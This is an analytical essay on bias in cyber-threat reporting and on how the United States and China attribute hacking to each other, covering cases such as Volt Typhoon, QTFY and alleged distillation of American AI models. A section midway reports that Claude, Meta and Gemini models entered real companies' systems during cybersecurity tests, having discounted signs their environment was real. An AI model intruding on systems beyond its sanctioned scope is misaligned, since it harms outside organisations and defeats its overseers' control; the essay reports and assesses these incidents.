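The decline may have other causes. Western hackers may have become better at hiding, and security researchers who discussed the paper on the Security Conversations podcast, in *The dark hole of 'friendlies' and Western APTs* (2025), debated whether stealth or self-censorship was to blame. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) Speakers on the same podcast complained in *The disappointing death of big-game APT reporting* (2026) that research of all kinds has also moved behind paywalls and into private groups.

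Paywalls don't explain much of the decline in the years that Yoffe and colleagues studied, because public reporting on hackers in general was growing. Suarez-Roman and colleagues counted a peak of 2,549 reports in 2021. Suarez-Roman and colleagues note that their findings differ from those of Yoffe and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. If the number of reports on Western hackers fell while the total grew, their share of the total fell even faster.

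Stealth is much harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody can count undetected operations. The admissions by Fox-IT, FireEye and the former CrowdStrike employee show that self-censorship explains some of the gap, but not how much.

American companies do occasionally expose American operations, especially old ones. In April 2026 SentinelOne published an analysis of Fast16, sabotage malware used in 2005, and found evidence that the United States may have made it, according to SecurityWeek. After two decades there was presumably no operation left to protect. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes how the malware fed false results to its likely victims, Iranian engineers, so that they would think their nuclear detonation tests were failing.

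### The part that money plays

Commercial incentives could produce a similar pattern even if companies had no patriotic motive. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that public threat reports are mainly advertisements for paid services, so companies prefer to write about novel techniques, important victims and adversaries that their customers already fear. Companies have little commercial reason to report on a dissident whose phone was infected.

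To test this, they compared 629 commercial reports from 2009 to 2018 with 71 from independent research centres. One of these centres is Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which Deibert directs and which investigates the hacking of activists and journalists. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 of those had it as their main subject.

The two groups of researchers also blamed different governments for these attacks on civil society. Commercial researchers attributed 35 of 40 to China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers attributed six to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Mexico, all American partners.

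These numbers are small, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay concede that independent centres have their own bias, towards civil society. They also did not set out to count operations by the United States itself. But their results suggest that companies can leave hacking by friendly governments out of their reports simply because covering it isn't good for business.

The same incentives also lead reports to leave out some of what rivals do. Citizen Lab found that Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China, had been targeting Tibetan activists. None of the five commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical clues. Anyone relying on those reports would have thought the group spied only on governments and companies.

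### How true reports add up to a false picture

Suppose two rival blocs, A and B, each carry out 100 operations a year, and security companies in bloc A publish reports on 40 of B's operations and 4 of A's. Their readers would see ten operations by B for every one by A, even though both blocs carry out the same number.

The ratio of reports that readers see is the true ratio of operations multiplied by the ratio of the publication rates. In this example, each side carried out 100 operations, and A's companies published 40% of the other side's but only 4% of A's, so readers see a ratio of (100 ÷ 100) × (0.40 ÷ 0.04) = 10. Readers can't correct for the publication rates, which are unknown because nobody knows how many operations there were. If A had carried out only 10 operations and its companies had published 40% of both sides' operations, readers would have seen the same 40 reports and 4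 reports, and the ratio of ten to one would have been accurate.

The apparent ratio can also change when the amount of hacking doesn't. If A's companies cut their reports on A's own operations from four to one while still publishing forty on the other side's, the ratio rises from 10:1 to 40:1. The decline that Yoffe and colleagues found would have this effect, and a reader could easily mistake the higher ratio for a surge in hacking by the other side.

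Reports from bloc B would help, but only if there were enough of them and people in A read them. Suppose that B's companies publish much less, and nothing about their own side:

| | Operations by A | Operations by B |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 100 | 100 |
| Published by A's companies | 4 | 40 |
| Published by B's companies | 4 | 0 |
| Visible to someone who reads both | Up to 8 | 40 |

Even a careful reader of both sides' reports now sees at least five operations by one side for every one by the other. Someone who reads only B's reports sees four operations by A and none by B, and has even less reason to suspect that both sides carry them out.

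### From reports to news stories

Companies choose which operations to publish reports on, and journalists then choose which of those to cover. Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, call the result a "double bias". They start with two Kaspersky reports. In 2014 the company described a group called The Mask as the most advanced in the world, and few journalists took notice. In 2018 it reported on Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted that year's Winter Olympics, amid more than 2,000 news stories about the attack.

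They then used regression to see which features of an operation were associated with more coverage. Operations that exploited previously unknown software flaws got significantly more, and those against military or financial targets got less. Disruptive attacks seemed to get more coverage than spying, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together, these features explained only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

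They also expected journalists to favour operations attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, but found no significant correlation. This is evidence against the idea that the press exaggerates whatever a rival does. But journalists could only choose from what the companies had published, so in the invented example, an even-handed press would still reproduce the ten-to-one ratio.

Press coverage can still come at an awkward moment for diplomats. The American company ThreatConnect told CyberScoop that in 2015 it briefed US agencies on a report about a Chinese hacking group before releasing it. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the report on its front page just as Xi Jinping was meeting President Obama. The two presidents reached their agreement on hacking anyway.

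### Kaspersky and the Chinese companies

Kaspersky has done more than any other company to report on Western hackers. In 2015 it published the first report on the Equation Group. A former American official told CyberScoop that the company had warned the US government beforehand. It apparently gave no warning before its 2018 report on Slingshot, an American military operation against Islamic State and al-Qaeda. American officials said that the Slingshot report deprived them of a valuable source of intelligence and may have put soldiers' lives at risk. Companies can therefore have a respectable motive for keeping quiet about operations by their own side, and some of those that did so probably had one.

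The Russian company Kaspersky also seems reluctant to report on operations by its own side. Current and former employees said in iTnews' *Infosec industry splits into political lines in the hunt for spies* that it had hesitated to publish research on at least two Russian hacking operations. It gave some paying customers a private report on one of them, but did not publish more widely until five months after the British company BAE Systems exposed the campaign. Kaspersky's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, said no government agency had ever asked the company to back away from an investigation.

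The pressure on Russian companies has probably grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) summarises an American think tank's study of three such companies and concludes that choosing a side has paid extremely well.

Chinese companies started later. In 2020, Qihoo 360 published a report on hackers it said worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency. When Pangu Lab accused an American intelligence agency, OODA Loop noted that this was only the second time a Chinese security company had publicly done so. Such reports are useful to anyone trying to estimate how much hacking the United States does and what kind. But a Chinese company would presumably run much greater risks by accusing its own government than FireEye would by accusing the NSA, so the reports can hardly be a fair sample of hacking in general.

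### AI developers join in

AI developers now publish threat reports too, based on how people use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. According to Lawfare, the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Congress called the company to testify about the campaign. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, October 2026).

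Together, these two disclosures name China, Russia and Iran, all adversaries of the United States, where both companies are based. Two disclosures are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's concerned propaganda, not hacking. But there are reasons to expect a larger sample to look similar, even if the companies are entirely fair.

Threat reports leave out these operations mainly because of developers' rules on who may use their products. If a developer refuses to serve Chinese state agencies, any use by them breaks its rules and may end up in a threat report, while an American agency that uses the same model under contract is a customer. If the Pentagon went ahead with its reported plan to buy AI tools for reconnaissance of Chinese power grids, no threat report would result, because the use would not count as misuse. A developer's terms of service can thus exempt American operations,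 much as the 2012 directive on cyber operations did, even if nobody intends them to.

A developer also sees only its own users. Lawfare raises the possibility that hostile groups will move to open-source or Chinese models, where American companies cannot watch them. If they do, American reports will mention fewer Chinese operations, whether or not the actual number has fallen.

Government contracts also give developers a financial reason for silence, much like the one security companies have. The effect of contracts is hard to distinguish from that of the rules on use, because either would keep American operations out of threat reports. A better test would be a case in which a friendly government broke the rules, for example by using an American model to spy on journalists without permission. If developers caught that government and left it out of their reports, contracts or loyalty would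 be the more likely explanation.

### When the intruder is the developer's own model

American AI companies have been more open about break-ins by their own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Security Conversations discussed admissions by Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta confirmed that its model had also entered a real company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed the same of Gemini, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

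The companies disclosed these cases themselves, which counts against the idea that they publish only what embarrasses a rival. It is weaker evidence about how they treat government operations, because a company can admit its own accident without exposing a customer or a secret intelligence programme.

The labels varied with the speaker. Journalists wrote that the models had "hacked" companies, and Security Conversations said they had "popped" them, slang for the same thing. Anthropic called its own cases "incidents", but in November 2025 it used the word "espionage" for Chinese operators' use of Claude to get into other people's systems.

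This may not be a double standard. The tool and the kind of target are similar, but there is evidence beyond the break-ins themselves that the motives differed. In the tests, the models reached real companies because of the configuration error, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. It still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

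Anthropic judges its own product fairly harshly, and the different labels seem justified. But most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic, and a Chinese official would have to trust the company's account. If a Chinese laboratory said that its model had entered an American company's network because of a configuration error, few people in Washington would accept that explanation without further evidence.

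## How the United States and China accuse each other of hacking

When one government accuses another of hacking, outsiders have to take part of the case on trust. Investigators start with technical evidence, such as malicious code, server addresses and the hours when the intruders are active, and add intelligence, most of which they keep secret. Officials then decide whether to name a culprit. Doing so may disrupt a summit or show the intruders how investigators caught them. The accused government usually denies the accusation within days and makes one of its own.

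### From evidence to denial: the QTFY case

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized, with a court's permission, internet domains that two hacking platforms depended on. It said that QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group employed by a company in Nanjing, had built and run both platforms. The accusation drew a denial within two days.

Much of the technical evidence is in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a 36-page advisory from the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force. More than half of the advisory lists file signatures, addresses and other traces that a network's owner can search for. The agencies also explain how the platforms worked. QScan distributed scanning jobs to a pool of machines, mostly rented outside China, and had over 200 ready-made exploits to try on whatever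 they found. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million jobs. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through hijacked devices such as home routers, so that it seemed to come from ordinary users.

Some of the evidence about who ran the platforms is concrete. An email account named after the group received complaints from its targets, including a healthcare organisation that wrote in August 2020 that "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Distinctive browser signatures from Chinese addresses indicated that both QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel used QTRouter. The agencies also claim that the company did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, but this is harder to check because they say only that their information comes from "incident response and investigative techniques". They also mistakenly printed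 one company's Chinese name beside three different organisations in their list of QTFY's partners.

Lumen, an American network company, supports part of the case. Uren (2026) notes in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that Lumen had tracked the same system for a year. Its research team, Black Lotus Labs, published its own report and indicators on the day of the government's announcement, which suggests that Lumen and the agencies coordinated. Beijing is also unlikely to accept an American company as a neutral source, but anyone can now compare Lumen's indicators with the government's.

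The Justice Department's press release made a stronger accusation than the agencies' advisory did. According to the advisory, the hackers scanned the US Senate's network in March 2026 and failed to get in. The press release, however, lists the Senate among "the victims of QTFY computer intrusion activity". Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, calls the episode an attack and adds that the FBI's affidavit does not explain whether it was aimed at particular senators or committees. The advisory covers only a sample of the group's activity, so the hackers may have got in on another occasion. Still, a reader of the press release would probably assume there was a break-in, and the agencies' timeline does not record one.

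American officials described the two countries' actions in very different terms. Attorney General Todd Blanche called China's hacking "indiscriminate", while the head of the Justice Department's national security division spoke of "going on the offensive". The contrast is a weak example of a double standard, because the American offensive consisted of a court order against domain names. The word "indiscriminate" also has some support, because the agencies say the hackers took data from more than 300 organisations around the world in May 2024.

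A fair comparison would need an example of an American intrusion into China. Lin Jian gave one the next day, citing the NSA's alleged attack on the National Time Service Center. According to Feng, Lin also called the United States a "hacking empire" and asked for dialogue on an equal footing.

The two governments had a similar exchange in October. CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* describes the new targets as scanning and phishing services used on three continents. Mao Ning again complained of double standards, but her reply, as printed in China Daily's *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (2026), does not use the phrase "hacking empire" or make a counter-accusation. The two governments had by then agreed to set up an AI incident channel, but one short news item is not enough to show that this softened her reply.

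### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been breaking into American critical infrastructure since mid-2021, including on Guam, where the United States has important military bases. The intruders used administrative tools already on the networks, so their activity was hard to distinguish from that of staff. Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published technical guidance the same day, with examples of commands that defenders should look for. China's Foreign Ministry called this a collective disinformation campaign.

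Microsoft was more confident about who the intruders were than about their purpose, and had only "moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024, American agencies had "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself for disruption. They reported that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years and that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. Buchanan and Cunningham also treat the choice of target as a clue to intent, but the agencies published no order or plan for the group to shut down any systems.

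By then the FBI had also disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic. Black Lotus Labs had discovered the botnet and found it had been active since at least February 2022. The disruption did not last. Uren cites Lumen's finding that a sister network has since more than doubled in size.

In April 2024 a Chinese state body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power, and that American agencies had presented the gang as Chinese state hackers to get money from Congress. Its main evidence was an overlap in internet addresses, which it drew from reports by two security companies, ThreatMon and Trellix.

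Both companies objected to how CVERC had used their work. Trellix had described Dark Power as an ordinary extortion gang, not as part of an intelligence operation. The overlap was also weak evidence, because hackers rent servers and send traffic through other people's machines, so unrelated groups can easily use the same address. CVERC maintained its theory in a second report in July and suggested that the companies had objected because of American pressure.

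CVERC's third report, in October 2024, focused more on Marble, a CIA program that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble can disguise malicious code and add text in Chinese, Russian and other languages, which could mislead an investigator about who wrote it. The leak is decent evidence that an American agency wanted such a tool, but it does little to explain Volt Typhoon. Its operators mostly used software already on their victims' networks, so they left little code of their own that could contain false clues.

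In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. According to the newspaper, Wang Lei, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, made indirect remarks linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans in the room took the remarks as an admission and a warning. China's embassy in Washington did not answer questions about the meeting and accused the United States of smearing China.

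The report deserves some weight, but it relies on American accounts of ambiguous remarks, and there is no public transcript. If the Americans understood Wang correctly, CVERC's ransomware theory was false and at least some Chinese officials knew it. His remarks would also suggest a motive, since a government that hopes to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan could regard hidden access to American infrastructure as a deterrent, and therefore as defensive. The Pentagon could describe its own "preparation of the environment" in the same way.

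### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long hacking campaign against the National Time Service Center, which broadcasts the time that China's banks, power grids, telephone networks and space launches depend on. The ministry said the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of phone to steal data from employees' phones. It said the NSA used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers in April 2023. Between August 2023 and June 2024, according to the ministry, the NSA deployed 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal networks and tried to reach the high-precision timing system.

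China released more evidence than it had for most earlier accusations. Its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, published a technical report describing the main tools and how they worked together. CNCERT likened one of them to DanderSpritz, NSA software that the Shadow Brokers group leaked in 2017. The phone attack is also plausible, because in 2023 Kaspersky documented a campaign that took over iPhones through iMessage, though Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

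The attribution to the NSA is less certain than the description of the tools. Anyone has been able to study and copy the leaked software for years, so a resemblance to it rules out fewer suspects than it would have in 2016. An outside analyst would need the recovered code and the centre's network records to test the comparison properly. No independent team has publicly confirmed the attribution.

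As in the Volt Typhoon case, the evidence leaves the motive unclear. The ministry listed the damage that disrupting China's clocks could do, and Lin later spoke of preparations for large-scale sabotage. An attempt to get into the timing system is consistent with such preparations, but also with a spy agency trying to learn how China's satellites and missiles keep time, or entering any system it could access.

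American officials did not address the details. The NSA said it would neither confirm nor deny such allegations, and the US embassy replied that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Lin made a similar counter-accusation in 2026. His claim that Washington had never responded was right in the sense that US officials had replied without addressing the substance of the allegations.

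### Paraguay's joint accusation

Governments sometimes accuse a rival jointly with a third country. On 10 July 2026 the United States and Paraguay announced that they had found "multiple threat actors" linked to China inside Paraguayan state systems, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. y Paraguay detectan "amenazas" ligadas a China que infiltraron sistemas paraguayos* (2026). Infobae's *Estados Unidos y Paraguay detectaron infiltraciones cibernéticas de actores vinculados a China* (2026) reports that they found the intruders in a joint review of government networks, and that officials did not specify which systems the intruders had entered.

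President Santiago Peña connected the attacks with Paraguay's recognition of Taiwan. Paraguay has recognized Taiwan since 1957 and is the only South American country that still does. Última Hora's *Ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that government officials, more cautiously, did not rule out Taiwan as the motive, and that the attacks took place over time rather than on a single day.

Some earlier evidence supports the Taiwan explanation. SOUTHCOM's *U.S. Strengthens Cybersecurity Partnership with Paraguay* (2024) identified the group Flax Typhoon in the country's networks, and Microsoft had already found that group spying on dozens of Taiwanese organisations. The 2024 statement named a group whose methods other researchers had described, but the 2026 statement named no group, so "linked to China" could mean an intelligence officer or a freelancer who sells to several customers. The FBI says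 that even QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government.

Paraguay's signature is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in Latin America, took part in the 2024 review. Diálogo Américas, a magazine the command publishes, describes a similar joint review in Costa Rica that also found hackers based in China. These reviews probably help countries that have few investigators of their own. But they don't provide independent confirmation, because the accuser helps find the evidence before the partner signs the statement.

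China's consulate in São Paulo dismissed the charge as calumny without valid proof, Claudia Peña reports in *China califica de "calumnia" denuncia de ciberespionaje de Paraguay y EE.UU* (2026). The complaint about proof was fair, since officials had published so little. Lin then urged other countries not to serve as American "geopolitical tools", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). That appeal attributes Paraguay's accusation entirely to American scheming and excludes the possibility that Paraguay had found intruders and was angry about it.

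### Copying AI models

The American accusation of September 2026 was about AI itself. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) summarises a document of 8 September in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training cheaper models on their answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the White House made a similar charge in April, shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing.

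The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls the advisory unusually specific. The advisory matches companies with the models they allegedly copied. Moonshot AI allegedly drew millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The agencies also describe fraudulent accounts and resellers that strip out identifying data. They were much more careful about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", without alleging that the government directed them.

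Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, write that the agencies "provided no evidence". It would be fairer to say they provided detailed assertions. Some numbers had come from the companies, including Anthropic's claim, reported by Lawfare, that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and its American competitors own the account records that could prove or disprove this, but they are also the alleged victims and have a commercial interest in the outcome.

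China disputed the description of distillation as an attack more than it disputed the facts. Its Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said that describing it as an attack was "a clear double standard". In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. That defence is in tension with the Ministry of Commerce's.

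The ministry's two cases are not equivalent, at least for models whose makers allow distillation. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone distil it, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to get around a prohibition. American developers' use of other people's writing would be a closer comparison. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and the US government issued no cybersecurity advisory about it.

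The agencies also recommended that American companies secretly and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Some suspects will be ordinary customers, who will then get worse answers. If a Chinese ministry told Chinese companies to do this to American users, American officials would very likely call it sabotage.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Act alleged | Evidence released | Independent confirmation | Accuser's word | Reply |
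|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (2023–24) | Hidden access to US infrastructure | Commands, methods, indicators; basis for the motive mostly secret | Microsoft and Lumen; allied agencies | "Pre-positioning" | Disinformation; a ransomware gang |
| National Time Service Center (2025) | NSA access to China's timekeeping networks | Dates, descriptions of tools, comparison with leaked NSA code | None public | Attack; later "pre-positioning" | No comment on details; China is the main threat |
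| Paraguay (July 2026) | Access to state networks | Almost none | None beyond the joint review | "Infiltration" | Calumny; Paraguay is a US tool |
| QTFY (August 2026) | Scanning, break-ins and data theft | Long list of indicators, timeline, affidavit | Lumen | "Indiscriminate hacking" | "Lacks evidence"; US is a "hacking empire" |
| AI distillation (September 2026) | Copying US models through false accounts | Claims by company and model | Only the alleged victims | "Malicious" distillation | Normal practice; double standard |

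The public evidence for both countries' accusations varies in strength. It is strongest for the American accusations over Volt Typhoon and QTFY, but it is weaker for the joint statement in Paraguay than for China's accusation over the Time Service Center. An official could reasonably believe more of the American accusations than the Chinese ones, but the evidence does not support accepting every American accusation and dismissing every Chinese one.

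Allied signatures make an accusation somewhat more credible, because every agency that signs would share the embarrassment if it proved wrong. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) joined British and Australian agencies in an advisory about Chinese networks of hijacked devices. But close allies also share intelligence, so several signatures may depend on one source. Overlap with company research is easier to check. According to a multinational advisory that CISA announced in August 2025, its indicators overlapped with industry reports on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone companies. American agencies can get this kind of support more easily than Chinese ones, partly because of the commercial bias in threat reporting.

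### Do Chinese accusations still lack evidence?

The best-known criticism of Chinese hacking accusations is *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), in which Dakota Cary of SentinelOne argued that the accusations lacked the technical analysis needed to check them. He wrote that Chinese reports mostly recycled leaked American documents until 2023, and that the accusers then largely stopped pretending to offer technical proof and simply made their claims in state media. SentinelOne has also linked Fast16 to the United States, so patriotism alone doesn't explain the criticism.

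The Time Service Center case no longer fits Cary's description well. CNCERT set out a sequence of events and described particular tools, which gives analysts specific claims to dispute. But its attribution to the NSA still relies on a comparison with leaked American software, the same kind of material Cary complained about, though CNCERT used it more carefully.

Other Chinese accusations from 2025 vary in the quality of their evidence. In April, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA operatives and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games, but published no evidence that would let outsiders check the names. In July, the Chinese company QiAnXin released a substantive technical report on NightEagle, a group that had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's email server software. The report placed the hackers in North America largely because of their working hours, which is weak evidence because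 hackers can work at night.

The claims that accompanied Lin's reply in August 2026 would mostly fail Cary's test. An unnamed expert told Feng that NightEagle had stolen emails from one organisation for nearly a year and had then begun targeting companies that use large AI models. The expert also said that another group, UTG-Q-020, had reached government office computers through contractors. The Chinese company 360 said "North American" groups had repeatedly attacked the energy, transport and telecommunications sectors. None of these claims came with addresses, file signatures or named victims. In the remarks that Global Times printed, Lin added nothing to what the ministry had published ten months earlier.

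Cary's criticism was mostly right in 2024 but is now too broad. Chinese agencies and companies sometimes produce reports that can be checked, though less often than their American counterparts do. Chinese spokesmen often simply assert that the evidence is irrefutable.

### What American accusers keep back

American accusations also leave out a lot. The agencies did not show how they knew about QTFY's dealings with Chinese intelligence, why they moved from moderate to high confidence about Volt Typhoon's purpose, or why they thought Beijing knew about distillation. In the Paraguay case, they did not name the hackers.

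Governments have a respectable reason to withhold evidence when they accuse others of hacking, since explaining how they caught one intruder teaches the next what to avoid. But some of the best evidence also comes from the accuser's own hacking. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many security researchers thought the published evidence was weak. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which helped explain why officials were so confident. The NSA's knowledge of BYZANTINE CANDOR, a Chinese hacking campaign, also came from its own hacking.

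Secrecy about evidence can help each country exempt itself from the standards it applies to the other. An American official who published everything about a Chinese intrusion might have to admit to an American intrusion into China. Chinese intelligence agencies presumably face the same problem, which may partly explain why their accusations include little evidence.

International standards do little to make either country give more evidence for its accusations. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". They did not say how much evidence is needed or who should judge it. American and British government lawyers have since said that international law does not require a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution.

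### Proposals for an independent body

Since 2014 several authors have proposed that someone other than the accuser should judge hacking accusations. Healey and colleagues (2014), in the Atlantic Council's *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, suggested a multilateral council that would attribute major attacks and adjudicate disputes about them. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study that Microsoft paid for, proposed a consortium that would exclude governments. Experts from universities and companies would investigate major incidents and publish their methods and findings.

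Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, doubted that a central body was the answer to the problem of attribution. She preferred to require governments by law to give enough evidence for others to check their claims, and to have many companies, researchers and states do the checking. The QTFY case is an example of how this can work, because Lumen's indicators and the government's are both public. In Paraguay's case, no such law applied, and the government easily avoided these checks.

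States have not set up an attribution body with real authority, partly because the countries with the most evidence are mostly the ones with the most operations to hide. They would have to share secrets with investigators from countries they spy on, and they would lose the freedom to stay quiet about an attack before a summit. An accused government could also refuse to open its networks or preserve its records. A body without governments would avoid some of these problems, but it would depend heavily on data from security companies, most of them Western, so Beijing would probably reject its findings.

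The nearest precedent is a 2018 vote by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, over Russian objections, to let its inspectors identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The inspectors have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia's rejection of their conclusions is discouraging, but their work still gave other governments a public record that did not come from Washington or Moscow.

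A similar body for hacking could examine the computers at the National Time Service Center, if China allowed it. It might be able to establish whether the NSA had broken into them, but it probably couldn't determine the NSA's purpose.

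## When blaming the rival more is justified

An American official could accept that both governments hack each other and that some accusations rest on thin evidence, but still think China deserves most of the blame. On this view, the two countries do different things, so it would be misleading to describe their actions in the same words.

### The case that China behaves worse

The official would probably start with theft for profit. In September 2015 President Obama said, with Xi Jinping beside him, that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The year before, his Justice Department had charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai cite an independent commission's estimate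 that stolen intellectual property costs the American economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 per cent. But they admit that hacking's effect on American competitiveness is hard to measure, and the commission's figure covers theft by any means, not just hacking.

Countries other than China have stolen commercial secrets. French intelligence did so throughout the 1980s, and Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, has said that a dozen or more countries steal American technology. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China has built an "ecosystem" for this theft, in which Chinese subsidiaries and consultancies recruit American staff and pass the staff's knowledge to state-owned companies.

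The scale of Chinese espionage gives only limited support for blaming China more than the United States. In ODNI's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), American intelligence officials call China "the broadest, most active, and persistent espionage threat" to the United States. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the think tank CSIS, lists 152 publicly reported incidents, 74% of them from 2010 to 2020. CSIS warns that part of the rise may come from closer attention and Washington's greater willingness to name China. Both sources show that China spies on the United States a great deal, but neither counts American operations against China, so they can't show which country spies more on the other.

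The official could also point to the choice of victims. Volt Typhoon broke into networks that American civilians depend on. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recorded suspected Chinese hackers sending malicious emails to dissidents in Hong Kong, and Citizen Lab found others targeting Tibetan activists. No evidence of a comparable American campaign against peaceful dissidents abroad has appeared so far. But independent researchers have caught governments that partner with the United States doing the same. An American who condemns China for this but excuses Saudi Arabia applies a double standard, even if the United States has not done it itself.

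The two countries also differ in how far the law restrains the state. Anyone can read the American statute on military cyber operations. Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to help the intelligence services and sets no significant limits on the power of the government or the Communist Party, according to *China Espionage Research Update, Q2, 2021* (Brazil, 2021). But American disclosure has not always been voluntary, since Obama's 2012 directive became public through a leak.

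Bill Drexel makes a similar argument about AI in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He calls the American approach to AI and the norms of war the "most coherent and well articulated", but he is comparing it with American policy on state power, genetics and catastrophic risk, not with China's approach. Elsewhere he compares the two countries directly, writing that China has "aggressively pioneered" AI tools for authoritarian rule and has a "deficient safety culture". He also criticises American companies for supporting such tools abroad.

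Drexel's account of the AI race leans towards blaming China more than the United States. He attributes part of the danger to China's "diplomatic intransigence", but justifies an American drive for "decisive technical superiority" on the grounds that competition is "unavoidably already underway". He may be right that China is harder to negotiate with, but a Chinese strategist could defend a Chinese build-up in the same terms.

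### The case that Washington drew the lines to suit itself

Farrell and Finnemore (2013), in *The End of Hypocrisy*, argued that the United States benefits from promoting rules that it breaks, and that leaks were making this harder to get away with. They wrote that most American politicians "do not recognize just how two-faced their country is", and did not accuse them of lying. As an example from outside hacking, Farrell told Goebel (2013), in *US policy shift needed*, that Washington campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons but never acknowledges that Israel has them.

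On hacking, Farrell and Finnemore expected Washington to contrast China's theft of commercial secrets with its own spying on military and political targets, but thought this would convince few foreigners. Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation asked where the hypocrisy was if American hacking really was different. The NSA had also stated on its own website that it collected foreign communications. *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014) reprints Cohen's rebuttal with a reply in which Farrell and Finnemore argued that the distinction appeals mainly to a small group of advanced countries with intellectual property to protect. They noted that the United States had laws encouraging the piracy of foreign technology when it was poorer.

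A rule can benefit the country that wrote it and still be fair. Wealthy people gain more than others from laws against burglary, but that doesn't excuse burglary. To show a double standard, a critic would need to find the United States breaking its own rule against spying to help its companies. Farrell and Finnemore's best example is the NSA's spying on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, which the Snowden documents revealed. This proves that American agencies spy on foreign companies, but Farrell and Finnemore cite no case in which the agencies gave what they found to Exxon or anyone else.

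Cohen is therefore more persuasive about commercial theft. But Farrell and Finnemore are right that American officials often condemn Chinese "cyber-incursions" in general, a charge that also applies to the NSA. Obama's directive went further by exempting lawful American operations.

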